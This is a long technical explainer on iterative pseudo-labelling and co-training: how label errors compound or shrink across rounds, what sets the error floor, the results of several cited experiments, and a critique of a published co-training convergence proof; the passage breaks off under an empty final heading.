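# Iterative pseudo-labelling: when errors compound, when they shrink, and what sets the lowest reachable error

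## The pseudo-labelling loop and the arithmetic of repeated error

Pseudo-labelling is a way of training a classifier when labels are scarce and raw data is plentiful. A person labels a few examples, and a model trained on them predicts labels for the rest. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. A new model then trains on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true. Most systems repeat this cycle several times, and each repetition is called a round.

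The method belongs to semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that combines labelled and unlabelled data. Medical imaging is a typical use. According to *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), self-training became popular there because annotating scans by hand is expensive and requires specialists. Language-model researchers also use it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) extends pseudo-labels from answers to the chains of reasoning that lead to them.

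The new model learns from the old model's mistakes as well as its correct labels, and over many rounds those mistakes may diminish or accumulate.

### One round of self-training

Suppose an online marketplace wants to separate advertisements for bicycles from all the others. Staff have labelled 100 advertisements by hand, and 10,000 remain unlabelled. In self-training a model, or its successor, learns from its own labels. With a model that reads the text of each advertisement, a round goes as follows:

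1. Train a model on the 100 labelled advertisements. This model is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on the 10,000 unlabelled advertisements. For each one it returns a class and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Accept the predictions whose confidence reaches a set level, say 0.9, as pseudo-labels. Leave the other advertisements unlabelled.
4. Train a second model, the student, on the 100 true labels and the accepted pseudo-labels together.
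5. Make the student the next teacher and go back to step 2.

*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), gives a general algorithm in which the loop ends when the unlabelled pool is empty or no remaining prediction passes step 3.

The level of 0.9 is the acceptance threshold. If 4,000 of the 10,000 predictions reach it, coverage is 40 per cent. A model's error rate is the share of examples it classifies wrongly, so it depends on which examples are counted. If the teacher is wrong on 20 per cent of all advertisements but on only 320 (8 per cent) of the 4,000 it labelled confidently, the student trains on labels that are 8 per cent wrong but must also classify the hard advertisements. In the arithmetic below, "error" means the error rate over all examples.

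Training cannot remove all of that error. Suppose a tenth of the advertisements read only "frame for sale, good condition", and that 70 in every 100 of these are for bicycle frames and 30 for picture frames. A text classifier does best by answering "bicycle" every time, which is wrong for the 30. If all the remaining advertisements are unambiguous, the lowest error any text classifier can reach is 3 per cent, which is called the Bayes error. A classifier's excess error is the part above the Bayes error, so the teacher, at 20 per cent, has an excess error of 17 percentage points. The Bayes error depends on the inputs. If the classifier is also given the photograph, most of the frames become easy to tell apart and the Bayes error drops.

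### One round of co-training

Co-training uses two models that each see a different part of the input, called a view. Here the views are the text and the photograph.

1. Train one model on the texts of the labelled advertisements and another on their photographs.
2. Run each model on its own view of the unlabelled advertisements.
3. Accept the confident predictions of each.
4. Pass the text model's pseudo-labels to the photograph model, and the photograph model's to the text model. Retrain both on the true labels plus the pseudo-labels they received.
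5. Repeat from step 2.

Each model therefore trains on labels from the other. If an advertisement reads "racing bike, 54 cm", the text model can label its picture for the photograph model, even if the picture is too badly lit for the photograph model to label confidently itself. Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, use this kind of loop and cap the number of pseudo-labels each model receives per round. The exchange provably helps only under certain conditions on how the two views relate. Without them, co-training has the same weakness as self-training, because a model's mistake can return to it through the other model's labels.

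With two models there are two error rates to follow. The larger of them is the worst-case error.

### Origins

Pseudo-labelling was studied before it had that name. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. The machine converges to the optimal detector when it learns from correct answers. Scudder showed that when it learns from its own output instead, it does not reach the optimum, though in any practical case it performs almost as well.

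*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) applied a pseudo-labelling loop to ambiguous words. In one corpus with 7,538 uses of "plant", the loop started with 82 uses labelled by the nearby word "life" and 106 by "manufacturing", and had to label the other 7,350. Over twelve words the method averaged 96.5 per cent accuracy, against 96.1 per cent for the same algorithm trained on hand-labelled text. The comparison is slightly tilted towards the loop, which could also use the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document; without that help it averaged 95.5 per cent. An example whose confidence fell below the threshold went back to the unlabelled pool, but some misleading clues could still become entrenched. This was an early example of what is now called confirmation bias, the tendency of a model trained on its own wrong labels to become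 more confident in them.

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training and tested it on sorting university web pages into course home pages and others. One classifier used the words on the page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Training started from 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers added their four most confident labels to a shared training set, so pseudo-labels could eventually outnumber true labels by twenty to one. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the page classifier's error fell from 12.9 to 6.2 per cent, the link classifier's from 12.4 to 11.6, and that of the two combined from 11.1 to 5.0. The worst-case error, the higher of the two classifiers' errors, fell only from 12.9 to 11.6, which misses most of the gain. Blum and Mitchell pointed out that these results came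 from one data set and one task.

Lee (2013) introduced the name in *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits as the first use of the method in deep learning for images. Lee's network gives every unlabelled image its most probable class, with no threshold, and recomputes these labels at every update of its weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error from 8.57 to 5.03 per cent with 600 labelled images and from 21.89 to 16.15 per cent with 100. The result seems to conflict with a claim by Amini and colleagues that a loop must accept only part of the data each round, because labelling everything at once would return a classifier no better than the first. That claim is true of a student that copies its teacher exactly. Lee's network evidently did not, though it had the advantage over a single pass of labelling that its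 labels kept changing and their weight in training rose slowly from zero.

### The recursion

Let e(k) be the error rate after k rounds. A student takes over part of its teacher's error through the pseudo-labels, and it adds some error that would be there whatever the teacher's quality, for instance because its training set is finite. The simplest equation with both parts is

e(k+1) = λe(k) + c

Each round multiplies the error by the contraction factor λ and then adds an error c. With λ = 0.8, a student keeps four fifths of its teacher's error. With λ above 1, retraining increases the inherited error, as happens when wrong pseudo-labels cause the student to misclassify similar examples.

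To solve the equation, look first for an error e\* that a round leaves unchanged. It has to satisfy e\* = λe\* + c, which gives e\* = c/(1−λ) as long as λ is not 1. Subtracting this from the recursion removes c:

e(k+1) − e\* = λ(e(k) − e\*)

Each round multiplies the distance from e\* by λ, so after k rounds

e(k) = c/(1−λ) + λᵏ(e(0) − c/(1−λ))

When λ lies between 0 and 1, λᵏ shrinks towards zero and the error settles at c/(1−λ), the error floor. When λ is exactly 1, the error rises by c every round, reaching e(0) + kc after k rounds. When λ exceeds 1, the distance from e\* grows geometrically. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) uses the same algebra in a related problem, to find the limiting error of models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real data and data from earlier models.

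Here are the three cases for a loop that starts at an error of 0.20 and adds 0.01 per round.

| Round | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.220 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.230 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.250 | 0.383 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.300 | 0.678 |
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.400 | above 1 |

The error in the first column approaches 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Its distance from this floor halves about every three rounds, so most of the improvement comes early. In the last column, the error passes one half, the error rate of random guessing in a balanced two-class problem, in round 8. By round 14 the equation gives an impossible error rate above 1, so a linear rule must have stopped describing the loop some time before then. After one round, however, the second and third columns differ by only two percentage points, which is too little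 to detect on a small test set.

The floor in the first column is 0.05, not 0.01, because part of the error c added in each round carries over into later rounds. A share λ of it remains after one round, λ² after two, and so on, while every round adds a fresh c. The total is c(1 + λ + λ² + …) = c/(1−λ), which is five times c at λ = 0.8, ten times at 0.9, and twenty times at 0.95. Pan and Woodard treat c itself as the floor when they describe their added-error term as the residual floor of their co-training loop, which leaves out the error carried over from earlier rounds.

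If λ is below 1, the error converges, but it falls only if it starts above c/(1−λ). With λ = 0.95 and the same starting error of 0.20 and c of 0.01, the floor is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, so retraining leaves the error unchanged. With λ = 0.97, the floor is 0.33, and the error rises from 0.20 towards that value, still converging geometrically.

Most proofs give the recursion as an inequality, e(k+1) ≤ λe(k) + c. If λ is below 1, c/(1−λ) is then an upper bound on the eventual error, and the actual error may be lower. The error may also shrink when λ is above 1, since the inequality only limits how large it can get.

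The second caution is that λ and c may change between rounds. If both are fixed and λ is positive, the error can move in only one direction, but real loops sometimes improve and then get worse. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, prove that this happens in a linear regression model with many parameters, where each new model is fitted to the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. Retraining averages away the noise in the original labels, which lowers the error, but it also gradually erases the signal, which raises it. Together, these effects make the error U-shaped over the rounds, so it is best to stop at the round where the error is lowest. No fixed pair of λ and c can produce that curve, and a λ estimated while the error is falling would wrongly predict further improvement after the lowest point.

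### Two questions for any loop

Anyone running a loop, or judging a claim about one, has to find out whether λ is below 1 and what c contains. The contents of c get less attention than λ, but a recommender system shows why they matter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?*, study a recommender that generates plausible user histories, filters them, and trains its successor on the real and generated histories together. This is a close relative of self-training, and their error bound has the form of the recursion. Write w for the weight on generated data, ρ for the factor by which good generated data shrinks the error, p for the share of bad histories that slip through the filter, E₀ for the error of the starting model and E_max for the largest possible error. Then

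λ = w(1−p)ρ and c = (1−w)E₀ + wpE_max

A leakier filter, meaning a larger p, does all its harm by raising c. It also makes λ smaller, so the loop reaches its floor sooner and looks better if judged on λ alone. For example, with w = 0.5, ρ = 0.8, E₀ = 0.20, E_max = 1 and a perfect filter, λ is 0.40, c is 0.10 and the floor is 0.167, a modest gain on the starting error of 0.20. If a tenth of the histories are bad ones that got through the filter, λ falls to 0.36 but c rises to 0.15, and the floor is 0.234, worse than the starting error. With these numbers, the gain is gone once about one history in twenty is bad.

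## How wrong pseudo-labels compound from round to round

### Copying the teacher and departing from it

The simplest student gives every advertisement the same class as its teacher did, so it makes the same mistakes and has the same error rate. As long as the data stay the same, repeating this for any number of rounds changes nothing. In the recursion, this case has λ = 1 and c = 0.

A real student disagrees with its teacher on some share δ of the inputs. It can be wrong only where the teacher was wrong or where the two disagree, so if the teacher's error is e, the student's is at most e + δ. The same argument with the two models swapped shows that it is at least e − δ. If the teacher's error is 20 per cent and the student disagrees with it on 5 per cent of the inputs, the student's error is between 15 and 25 per cent. If every later student also disagrees with its teacher on a share δ of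 the inputs, the error after k rounds is at most e(0) + kδ. This bound rises by δ each round, like a recursion with λ = 1 and c = δ. In this example it reaches 50 per cent, the level of random guessing, after six rounds.

That guarantee covers the worst case, in which every disagreement is a new mistake. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right wherever they disagree. If the teacher's error is e, and the student corrects the teacher on a share b of the inputs but gets wrong a share h that the teacher got right, the student's error is e − b + h, where b + h = δ, the share on which they disagree. The student can therefore improve on its teacher only by disagreeing with it, and the error falls from one round to the next only if corrections outnumber new mistakes.

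*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) describes two common designs that come close to exact copying. The first uses soft labels, meaning that the student trains on the teacher's probabilities and not just on the most probable class. If the two models have the same form, the teacher's parameters already minimise the loss on those labels, so training may leave them unchanged. The second uses hard labels, which keep only the most probable class, without regularisation to keep the parameters small. Multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by a large number then fits the pseudo-labels perfectly without changing any predictions. On fixed data, neither design compounds or corrects errors.

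### How a confident mistake spreads

In confirmation bias, the student departs from its teacher mainly by adding mistakes that resemble the old ones. Take the 10,000 unlabelled advertisements again, and suppose that 1,000 of them are for helmets, pumps and other accessories. These do not count as bicycles, but nearly all of them contain the word "bike". About ten of the 100 hand-labelled advertisements are for accessories, too few to teach the first model the difference, and it classifies 600 of the 1,000 as bicycles. The first round then goes like this:

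1. The teacher's confidence is 0.9 or more on 200 of those 600 mistakes, so they pass the acceptance threshold. Another 50 accessories pass with the correct label.
2. The student trains on 200 accessories labelled "bicycle" and about 60 labelled correctly, counting the hand-labelled ones. It mostly fits the larger group.
3. As training continues, the student's confidence in the 200 wrong labels rises towards 1.
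4. The other accessory advertisements use much the same words, so the student's confidence that they are bicycles rises as well. In round 2, with the student as teacher, 500 mislabelled accessories pass the threshold.

The table follows this invented example for three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels accepted | 4,000 | 5,500 | 7,000 |
| Wrong pseudo-labels accepted | 320 (8%) | 660 (12%) | 1,050 (15%) |
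| of these, accessories | 200 | 500 | 850 |
| of these, other advertisements | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| Teacher's mistakes on all 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,200 |
| of these, accessories | 600 | 800 | 950 |
| of these, other advertisements | 1,400 | 1,300 | 1,250 |

The share of wrong labels among those accepted nearly doubles, yet the teacher's overall error rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, because the loop corrects mistakes on the other 9,000 advertisements while it reinforces those on accessories. Between the first two rounds, the number of mistakes on accessories is multiplied by 1.33, the number of other mistakes by 0.93, and the total by 1.05. A single λ fitted to the total would hide both changes. It also wouldn't show that the growth must soon stop, because there are only 1,000 accessories to get wrong.

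Meanwhile, coverage rises from 40 to 70 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for progress. A stricter threshold would admit fewer wrong labels at first, but it cannot filter out mistakes the model already makes with high confidence.

### Where the term comes from

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for people's tendency to favour evidence that supports what they already believe. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, applied the term to a network that generates its own training targets, some of which are wrong. If training gives these targets too much weight, the penalty for departing from them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying labelled examples, and the network stops learning anything new. They used the term mainly to mean that the network's mistakes are hard to correct. Later definitions added the network's rising confidence in those mistakes.

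Tarvainen and Valpola's remedy was a better teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's over many training steps. Its predictions are usually more accurate than the latest student's. They tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 250 labelled images. Training on the labels alone gave an error of 27.77 per cent, using the network as its own teacher gave 9.69 per cent, and using the averaged teacher gave 4.35 per cent. With all 73,257 labels, the last two methods tied at 2.50 per cent, so the better teacher helped only when true labels were scarce. Tarvainen and Valpola also weighted recent versions of the student more heavily early in training, so that the first, inaccurate versions would quickly stop affecting the average. The teacher changes at every training step, so there are no separate rounds, but its mistakes can feed back in the same way.

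### The 2019 image experiments

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested how much damage confirmation bias does and what reduces it. Their networks and images were small by present standards, so the results help explain the mechanism but don't show how well current systems perform.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 500 or 4,000 true labels. A 13-layer network first trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on the labelled images alone. It then trained for 400 epochs on all the images. Each epoch was one round, at the end of which the network's predictions replaced the pseudo-labels. There was no acceptance threshold. Every version used soft labels, which Arazo and colleagues had found worked better than hard ones. The loss always included two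 extra terms, one to discourage the network from putting all images in the same class and one to concentrate each prediction on a single class.

Arazo and colleagues added two measures to this plain version, separately and together. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportions, so an image made of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent lorry has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 lorry". This makes the network less confident. The second guarantees at least 16 true labels in each batch of 100 images. A random batch would contain only about one, because the whole training set has only 500. They also ran all four versions on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The figures are percentage error rates on held-out validation images.

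| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling seems to have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the 500 labels alone had a test error of 43.64 per cent, though the comparison is not exact because that network also used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and stronger image augmentation. With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labelling clearly helped, with an error of 11.40 per cent against 19.26 per cent for training on the labels alone. Whether the procedure helped or harmed therefore depended on how accurate the network was when it began to label. Plain pseudo-labelling already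 used soft labels, so they did not prevent the harm.

Adding more true labels to each batch helps only up to a point. With mixup and 500 labels, raising the minimum number of true labels per batch from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68 to 19.40 per cent.

Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was on the images it got wrong. Their measure averages the negative logarithms of the predicted class probabilities. With ten classes, it is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal and 4.15 when one is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each. In plain pseudo-labelling, this certainty rose sharply during training, as expected from confirmation bias. Mixup reduced it. With 500 labels, adding the minimum number of true labels to mixup reduced it only slightly more, but the error fell from 32.10 to 13.68 per cent. Certainty on wrong predictions is therefore evidence of confirmation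 bias, but a poor guide to how much error the bias causes.

The combined method was also sensitive to the choice of network and the amount of dropout. In the same setting, its error was 13.68 per cent with the 13-layer network and 29.50 per cent with Wide ResNet-28-2. Light dropout cut the Wide ResNet's error to 14.14 per cent, but heavier dropout raised it to 30.56 per cent. Arazo and colleagues attribute the failure to the network fitting the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones.

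A later experiment suggests that the damage happens early. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, used an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes and FlexMatch, a pseudo-labelling method with adjustable thresholds. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the loop corrected few of its remaining mistakes. Wen and colleagues then added better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering, for a short period at different points in training. Averaged over 20 runs, these labels helped most when added at the start. However, the study measured confirmation bias by final pseudo-label accuracy, which cannot separate mistakes that the loop added from mistakes that it failed to remove.

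### Training too long in each round

The number of epochs per round controls how closely the student fits its pseudo-labels. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (August 2026), Sanders, Henter and colleagues varied this number for a model that reads text aloud with a chosen emotion or with emphasis on chosen words. Training it requires expensive recordings labelled for emotion and emphasis.

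Sanders and colleagues use the speech model itself as the labeller. The model first trains for 100 epochs on a small labelled set. To label a new recording, they freeze the model and adjust only its label input until the model reproduces the recording as closely as it can. The genuine label nearest to the adjusted input becomes the pseudo-label. The model then trains on the true labels and all the pseudo-labels for another 3, 10 or 50 epochs before the next round of labelling.

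They measured the pseudo-labels on held-out recordings with the F1 score, which is high only if the labeller finds most of the emphasised words and raises few false alarms. In the emphasis task with 1 per cent of the labels, training for 50 epochs per round lowered F1 from about 0.45 to about 0.24. In the emotion task, it left the pseudo-labels worse than the starting model's at every amount of labelled data. Ten epochs per round gave the most consistent results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

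An exact copy would have kept its teacher's error, so close fitting alone does not explain the fall. Sanders and colleagues point to earlier findings that deep networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. On this account, a short round learns what most of the pseudo-labels have in common, and a long one also fits the individual mistakes. They also suggest that long training may improve the general quality of the speech but make the model less responsive to its labels. Under their method, a model that barely responds to its labels is also a bad labeller. The experiment does not separate these two explanations or hold total training constant. After the same number of rounds, the 50-epoch model has trained five times as long as the 10-epoch one.

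The gains depended on how many true labels the loop started with. With 1 per cent of the emotion labels, repeated rounds raised F1 from about 0.33 to 0.40. With 0.5 per cent (50 recordings), F1 stayed flat, and with 20 per cent the loop did not help in either task. Where F1 rose, the speech usually improved too. Sanders and colleagues trained models from scratch on the best round's labels and compared them with models trained on the first round's labels. Listeners preferred the best-round models in three of four comparisons and had no preference in the fourth, the emotion task with 1 per cent of the labels.

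During the loop, the speech model kept its parameters between rounds, so mistakes could persist in the parameters as well as in the labels. Some researchers therefore start each round with a fresh network. *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026) does this in a loop that labels ions with their electric charge. It argues that resetting all the parameters prevents confirmation bias, because only the updated labels pass from one cycle to the next. But the labels can carry the bias by themselves. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, also resets its model every round. Its pseudo-labels improved quickly at first, as a correction step removed the obvious errors, but their overlap with the true outlines then levelled off between 76.4 and 76.7 per cent. The remaining errors recurred in the same places. The calibration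 loop may be better protected because charges must be whole numbers, a fact that does not depend on the network's predictions.

### Data that shift between rounds

The underlying data stayed the same in all these experiments. In practice they often change, for example because sensors age or fashions change, and a model then has to label data unlike those it trained on. Even a student that copies its teacher exactly can then become less accurate.

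Kumar and colleagues tested self-training on photographs from American school yearbooks, which a model had to sort by gender. The labelled photographs were from 1905 to 1935. The model was about 98 per cent accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75 per cent accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77 per cent. Working forward through unlabelled photographs from the years in between, with a new round of self-training for each batch, raised it to 84 per cent.

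The difference was much larger for handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. On the most rotated digits, the original model was 32 per cent accurate, direct self-training reached 33 per cent, and gradual self-training reached 88 per cent. Pooling all the unlabelled digits regardless of order gave only 38 per cent. The gradual method works because each batch differs so little from the last that the teacher labels most of it correctly.

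#### The exponential bound

Each round still introduces some mistakes, and Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on how fast they can build up. Their theorem covers linear classifiers and limits the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer at least a set margin from the decision boundary, and between 0 and 1 for a right answer closer than that. The average ramp loss is never smaller than the error rate, so a limit on the loss also limits the error.

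Suppose the teacher's loss on the old data is L, and each example moves by at most a fraction s of the margin between rounds, where s < 1. The proof has three steps.

1. The teacher can mislabel an example after the shift only if the example was already wrong or lay within s of the boundary, in units of the margin. Each such example contributed at least 1 − s to the old loss, so their share is at most L/(1−s). This is the largest possible share of wrong pseudo-labels.
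2. Let L\* be the loss of the best available classifier, measured against the true labels of the new data. Measured against the pseudo-labels, its loss is at most L\* + L/(1−s). The student minimises the loss on the pseudo-labels, so it does at least as well, apart from an error due to the finite sample.
3. Measuring the student against the true labels again can add the share of wrong pseudo-labels a second time.

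The student's loss is therefore at most

2L/(1−s) + L\* + a sampling error of order 1/√n

where n is the number of unlabelled examples per round. This is the recursion with λ = 2/(1−s), and c is the sum of the other two terms. Since λ is at least 2, the bound can never show that the error shrinks. After T rounds it is λᵀ⁺¹ times the sum of the initial loss and the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues shorten this to exp(cT) times the initial error, where c is simply a constant and not the added error. Even with an almost imperceptible shift, unlimited data and an initial loss of 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after six rounds and says nothing from then on.

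Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the error grows exponentially, so a better proof could not rule out such growth under the same assumptions. All the examples lie on a line, and the classifier puts its boundary at 0. The negative examples, half of the total, lie at −10. Nearly all the positive examples lie at about 1, but a few, making up 1 per cent of all the data, lie on the wrong side of the boundary at −0.1. In the first round, another 0.5 per cent of the data moves from 1 to 0.5, still on the correct side. In the second round it moves to −0.1, where the classifier labels it negative. The student fits these labels, so the boundary stays at 0. The number of examples that move in this way then doubles every two rounds. The error starts at 1 per cent and, after every second round, is 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 8.5, 16.5 and 32.5 per cent. After 14 rounds every positive example is on the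 wrong side. A boundary at −5 would have classified every example correctly throughout.

Only the exponential form of Kumar and colleagues' bound is tight, though they call their analysis tight because of this example. The error in the example roughly doubles every two rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round, while the theorem allows a factor of 5 for shifts of that size. The student is an exact copy of its teacher for most of the run. The error rises because data cross a boundary that the pseudo-labels keep fixed.

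#### Growth without a shift, and a case with none

If the data do not change, the loss grows at most linearly. Kumar and colleagues prove that a loss that starts at L is at most (T+1)L after T rounds, so an initial loss of 0.01 can reach at most 0.15 after 14 rounds. This bound has the same form as e(0) + kδ, with the initial loss in place of δ. They prove this by tracking the amount of data close to the decision boundary, which is at most L at the start and never increases under self-training. The loss added in any round cannot exceed this amount. Tracking only the total loss would not be enough, because they also give an example in which one round of self-training on unchanged data nearly doubles it, and repeating that increase every round would again give exponential growth.

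Errors may not accumulate at all if the data meet stronger assumptions. Kumar and colleagues consider two classes that form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with unlimited unlabelled data. If the first classifier is close to the best one and the clouds move little between rounds compared with the distance between them, an idealised version of self-training recovers the best classifier in every round. The shape of the clouds determines where the boundary belongs, so small errors in the teacher do not carry over.

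Their experiments also show that the student's predictions must be able to differ from its teacher's. On the rotated digits, gradual self-training with hard labels and regularisation was 83.8 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent without regularisation and to 44.1 per cent with soft labels. Arazo and colleagues, however, preferred soft labels. The difference is probably due to an extra term in their loss, which concentrates each prediction on one class and so has much the same effect as hard labels.

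The kind of gradual shift also matters. In another version of the digit experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced a twentieth of the upright digits with strongly rotated ones in each round, instead of rotating the images step by step. The mixture changed slowly, but each new digit was as unfamiliar as if the whole set had changed at once, and accuracy was only 33.5 per cent.

#### The additive bound

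Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with growth in proportion to the number of rounds. Write L₀ for the initial loss and Δ for the average shift between consecutive rounds. The final loss is then at most

L₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where O hides constant factors and Õ hides logarithms as well. The initial loss now appears once, without a multiplier. Wang and colleagues measure the shift by a Wasserstein distance, which is a measure of how far examples have to move to turn one data set into the next. Theirs can average over the examples, whereas Kumar and colleagues use the largest distance that any example moves.

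The main assumptions concern smoothness. The classifier's output may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the loss by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the output or the label. The inputs must also be bounded and the class of models not too complex. The smoothness assumptions imply that the loss of any fixed classifier changes between two rounds by at most a constant times the shift. The proof also assumes that the student's predictions equal its teacher's on every training example, so retraining adds only a sampling error of order 1/√n.

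That step removes the factor of 2. It is reasonable when the student trains on the teacher's raw outputs, because the teacher itself fits those labels perfectly. It does not generally hold for the regularised students with hard labels that Kumar and colleagues analysed, because those students often cannot fit their pseudo-labels with the required margin. Wang and colleagues treat hard labels as a small modification of the loss, but that modification affects the step that removes the factor of 2.

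The bound is also of little use for judging whether retraining helps. On the rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 88 per cent accuracy, against 32 per cent for the model that was never retrained. Judged by their bounds alone, however, the untouched model would be at least as good, because its loss after T rounds is at most L₀ plus a constant times TΔ, without any of the sampling terms.

The additive bound is also consistent with the exponential example. There, the number of examples that move doubles every two rounds, so the average shift grows and TΔ rises about as fast as the error. The bound grows linearly in T only if the average shift per round stays the same.

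When the start and end of a shift are fixed, adding intermediate rounds makes each step smaller, but each round adds sampling error. Wang and colleagues infer that there is a best number of rounds. In their tests on four data sets, averaged over 20 runs, the final error fell as they added rounds and then rose again, as expected. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, extend the analysis and recommend spacing the intermediate data evenly along the shortest path between start and end. Their method generates intermediate data where they are missing.

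Label accuracy can also fall without compounding, because the task itself becomes harder. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes models that train on larger problems each round, with labels assembled from their answers to smaller pieces. On a task of finding routes through a grid, the share of correct labels fell from 99.1 per cent in round 1 to 93.8 per cent in round 12. On an addition task, it fell from 38.0 to 3.2 per cent without a filter to remove bad labels, but stayed above 96 per cent in every round with one. The paper attributes the fall on the addition task to the growing share of sums in which a digit has to carry from one piece to the next. Telling compounding from growing difficulty in such a loop would require testing each round's model on problems of the same size.

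## Checking the mixing-weight proof that worst-case error shrinks

None of the bounds for shifting data has a contraction factor below 1, so none can show that retraining lowers the error. Pan and Woodard give a proof for co-training with a factor below 1. According to their theorem, the worst-case error shrinks geometrically towards a small floor. The last step of the proof is wrong and its supporting lemma has a gap, but one further assumption would make the argument work.

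### The published argument

Pan and Woodard make three assumptions. The first is that each view is sufficient, so an ideal classifier could get every advertisement right from the text alone or the photograph alone. The second is that the views are conditionally independent, which means that once the class is known, the text gives no further information about the photograph. The third is that the pseudo-labels each model passes to the other are reliable. The bicycle advertisements would violate at least the first two. "Frame for sale, good condition" is not enough text to classify an advertisement, and a dealer who writes a careful description probably also takes a well-lit picture.

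Their Lemma 3.4 concerns a single retraining. Write e₁ for the error of the model that is about to retrain and e₂ for its peer's error. If the peer is the more accurate of the two, then retraining on enough of its confident pseudo-labels gives an expected error of at most

(1−α)e₁ + αe₂ + ξ

where α is the mixing weight and ξ is a sampling error that vanishes as the training set grows. A weighted average of two different numbers is below the larger one, so with enough data the weaker model improves.

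Theorem 3.5 replaces ξ with a fixed amount c_min, which stands for irreducible noise and the effects of limited data, and applies the bound to both models in every round:

next e₁ ≤ (1−α)e₁ + αe₂ + c_min

next e₂ ≤ (1−α)e₂ + αe₁ + c_min

From these two inequalities Pan and Woodard conclude that the worst-case error M satisfies

next M ≤ (1−α)M + c_min

This is the recursion with λ = 1−α. With α = 0.4, each round would remove 40 per cent of the worst-case error before adding c_min. The programme of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper with the same abstract, and there seems to be no corrected version or published reply.

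### The missing term

To bound the larger of the two new errors, the proof replaces both old errors with the larger one:

(1−α)M + αM + c_min = M + c_min

Pan and Woodard write this line correctly, and it allows the worst-case error to rise by c_min every round. They then set λ = 1−α and give the bound as λM + c_min, which drops the term αM without any justification in the proof.

For a counterexample, suppose both models are wrong on 20 per cent of the advertisements and retraining changes neither. Both inequalities hold, because the weighted average of 0.20 and 0.20 is 0.20 for any α. With α = 0.4 and c_min = 0, the theorem's upper bound on the worst-case error after one round is 0.12, but that error is still 0.20.

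The proof cannot rule out equal errors by assuming a more accurate peer, because the theorem needs the bound for both models, and they cannot each be more accurate than the other. Ruling out only exact ties doesn't help much either. If the errors are 0.20 and 0.199, the inequalities still allow a worst-case error of 0.1996 after one round.

More generally, if m is the smaller of the two errors, the worse model's bound without c_min is M − α(M−m). This equals (1−α)M only when m is zero, so the published rate is correct only if the peer makes no mistakes. Even then, the rate may not last, because the peer also learns from the weaker model and may have an error of αM by the next round.

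The discrepancy can be large when α = 1, which the proof of the lemma allows. The two models can then swap error rates, which leaves the worst-case error unchanged. The published formula, however, gives λ = 0, which would reduce the worst-case error to c_min in a single round.

Even if λ = 1−α were correct, the error carried over between rounds would raise the floor from c_min to c_min/α, which is 2.5 times c_min when α = 0.4. Pan and Woodard's proof supports the higher floor, since it guarantees a decrease only while c_min < αM, or equivalently M > c_min/α. They also include the Bayes error in c_min, so the loop could stop at a multiple of the lowest achievable error.

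### What the inequalities allow

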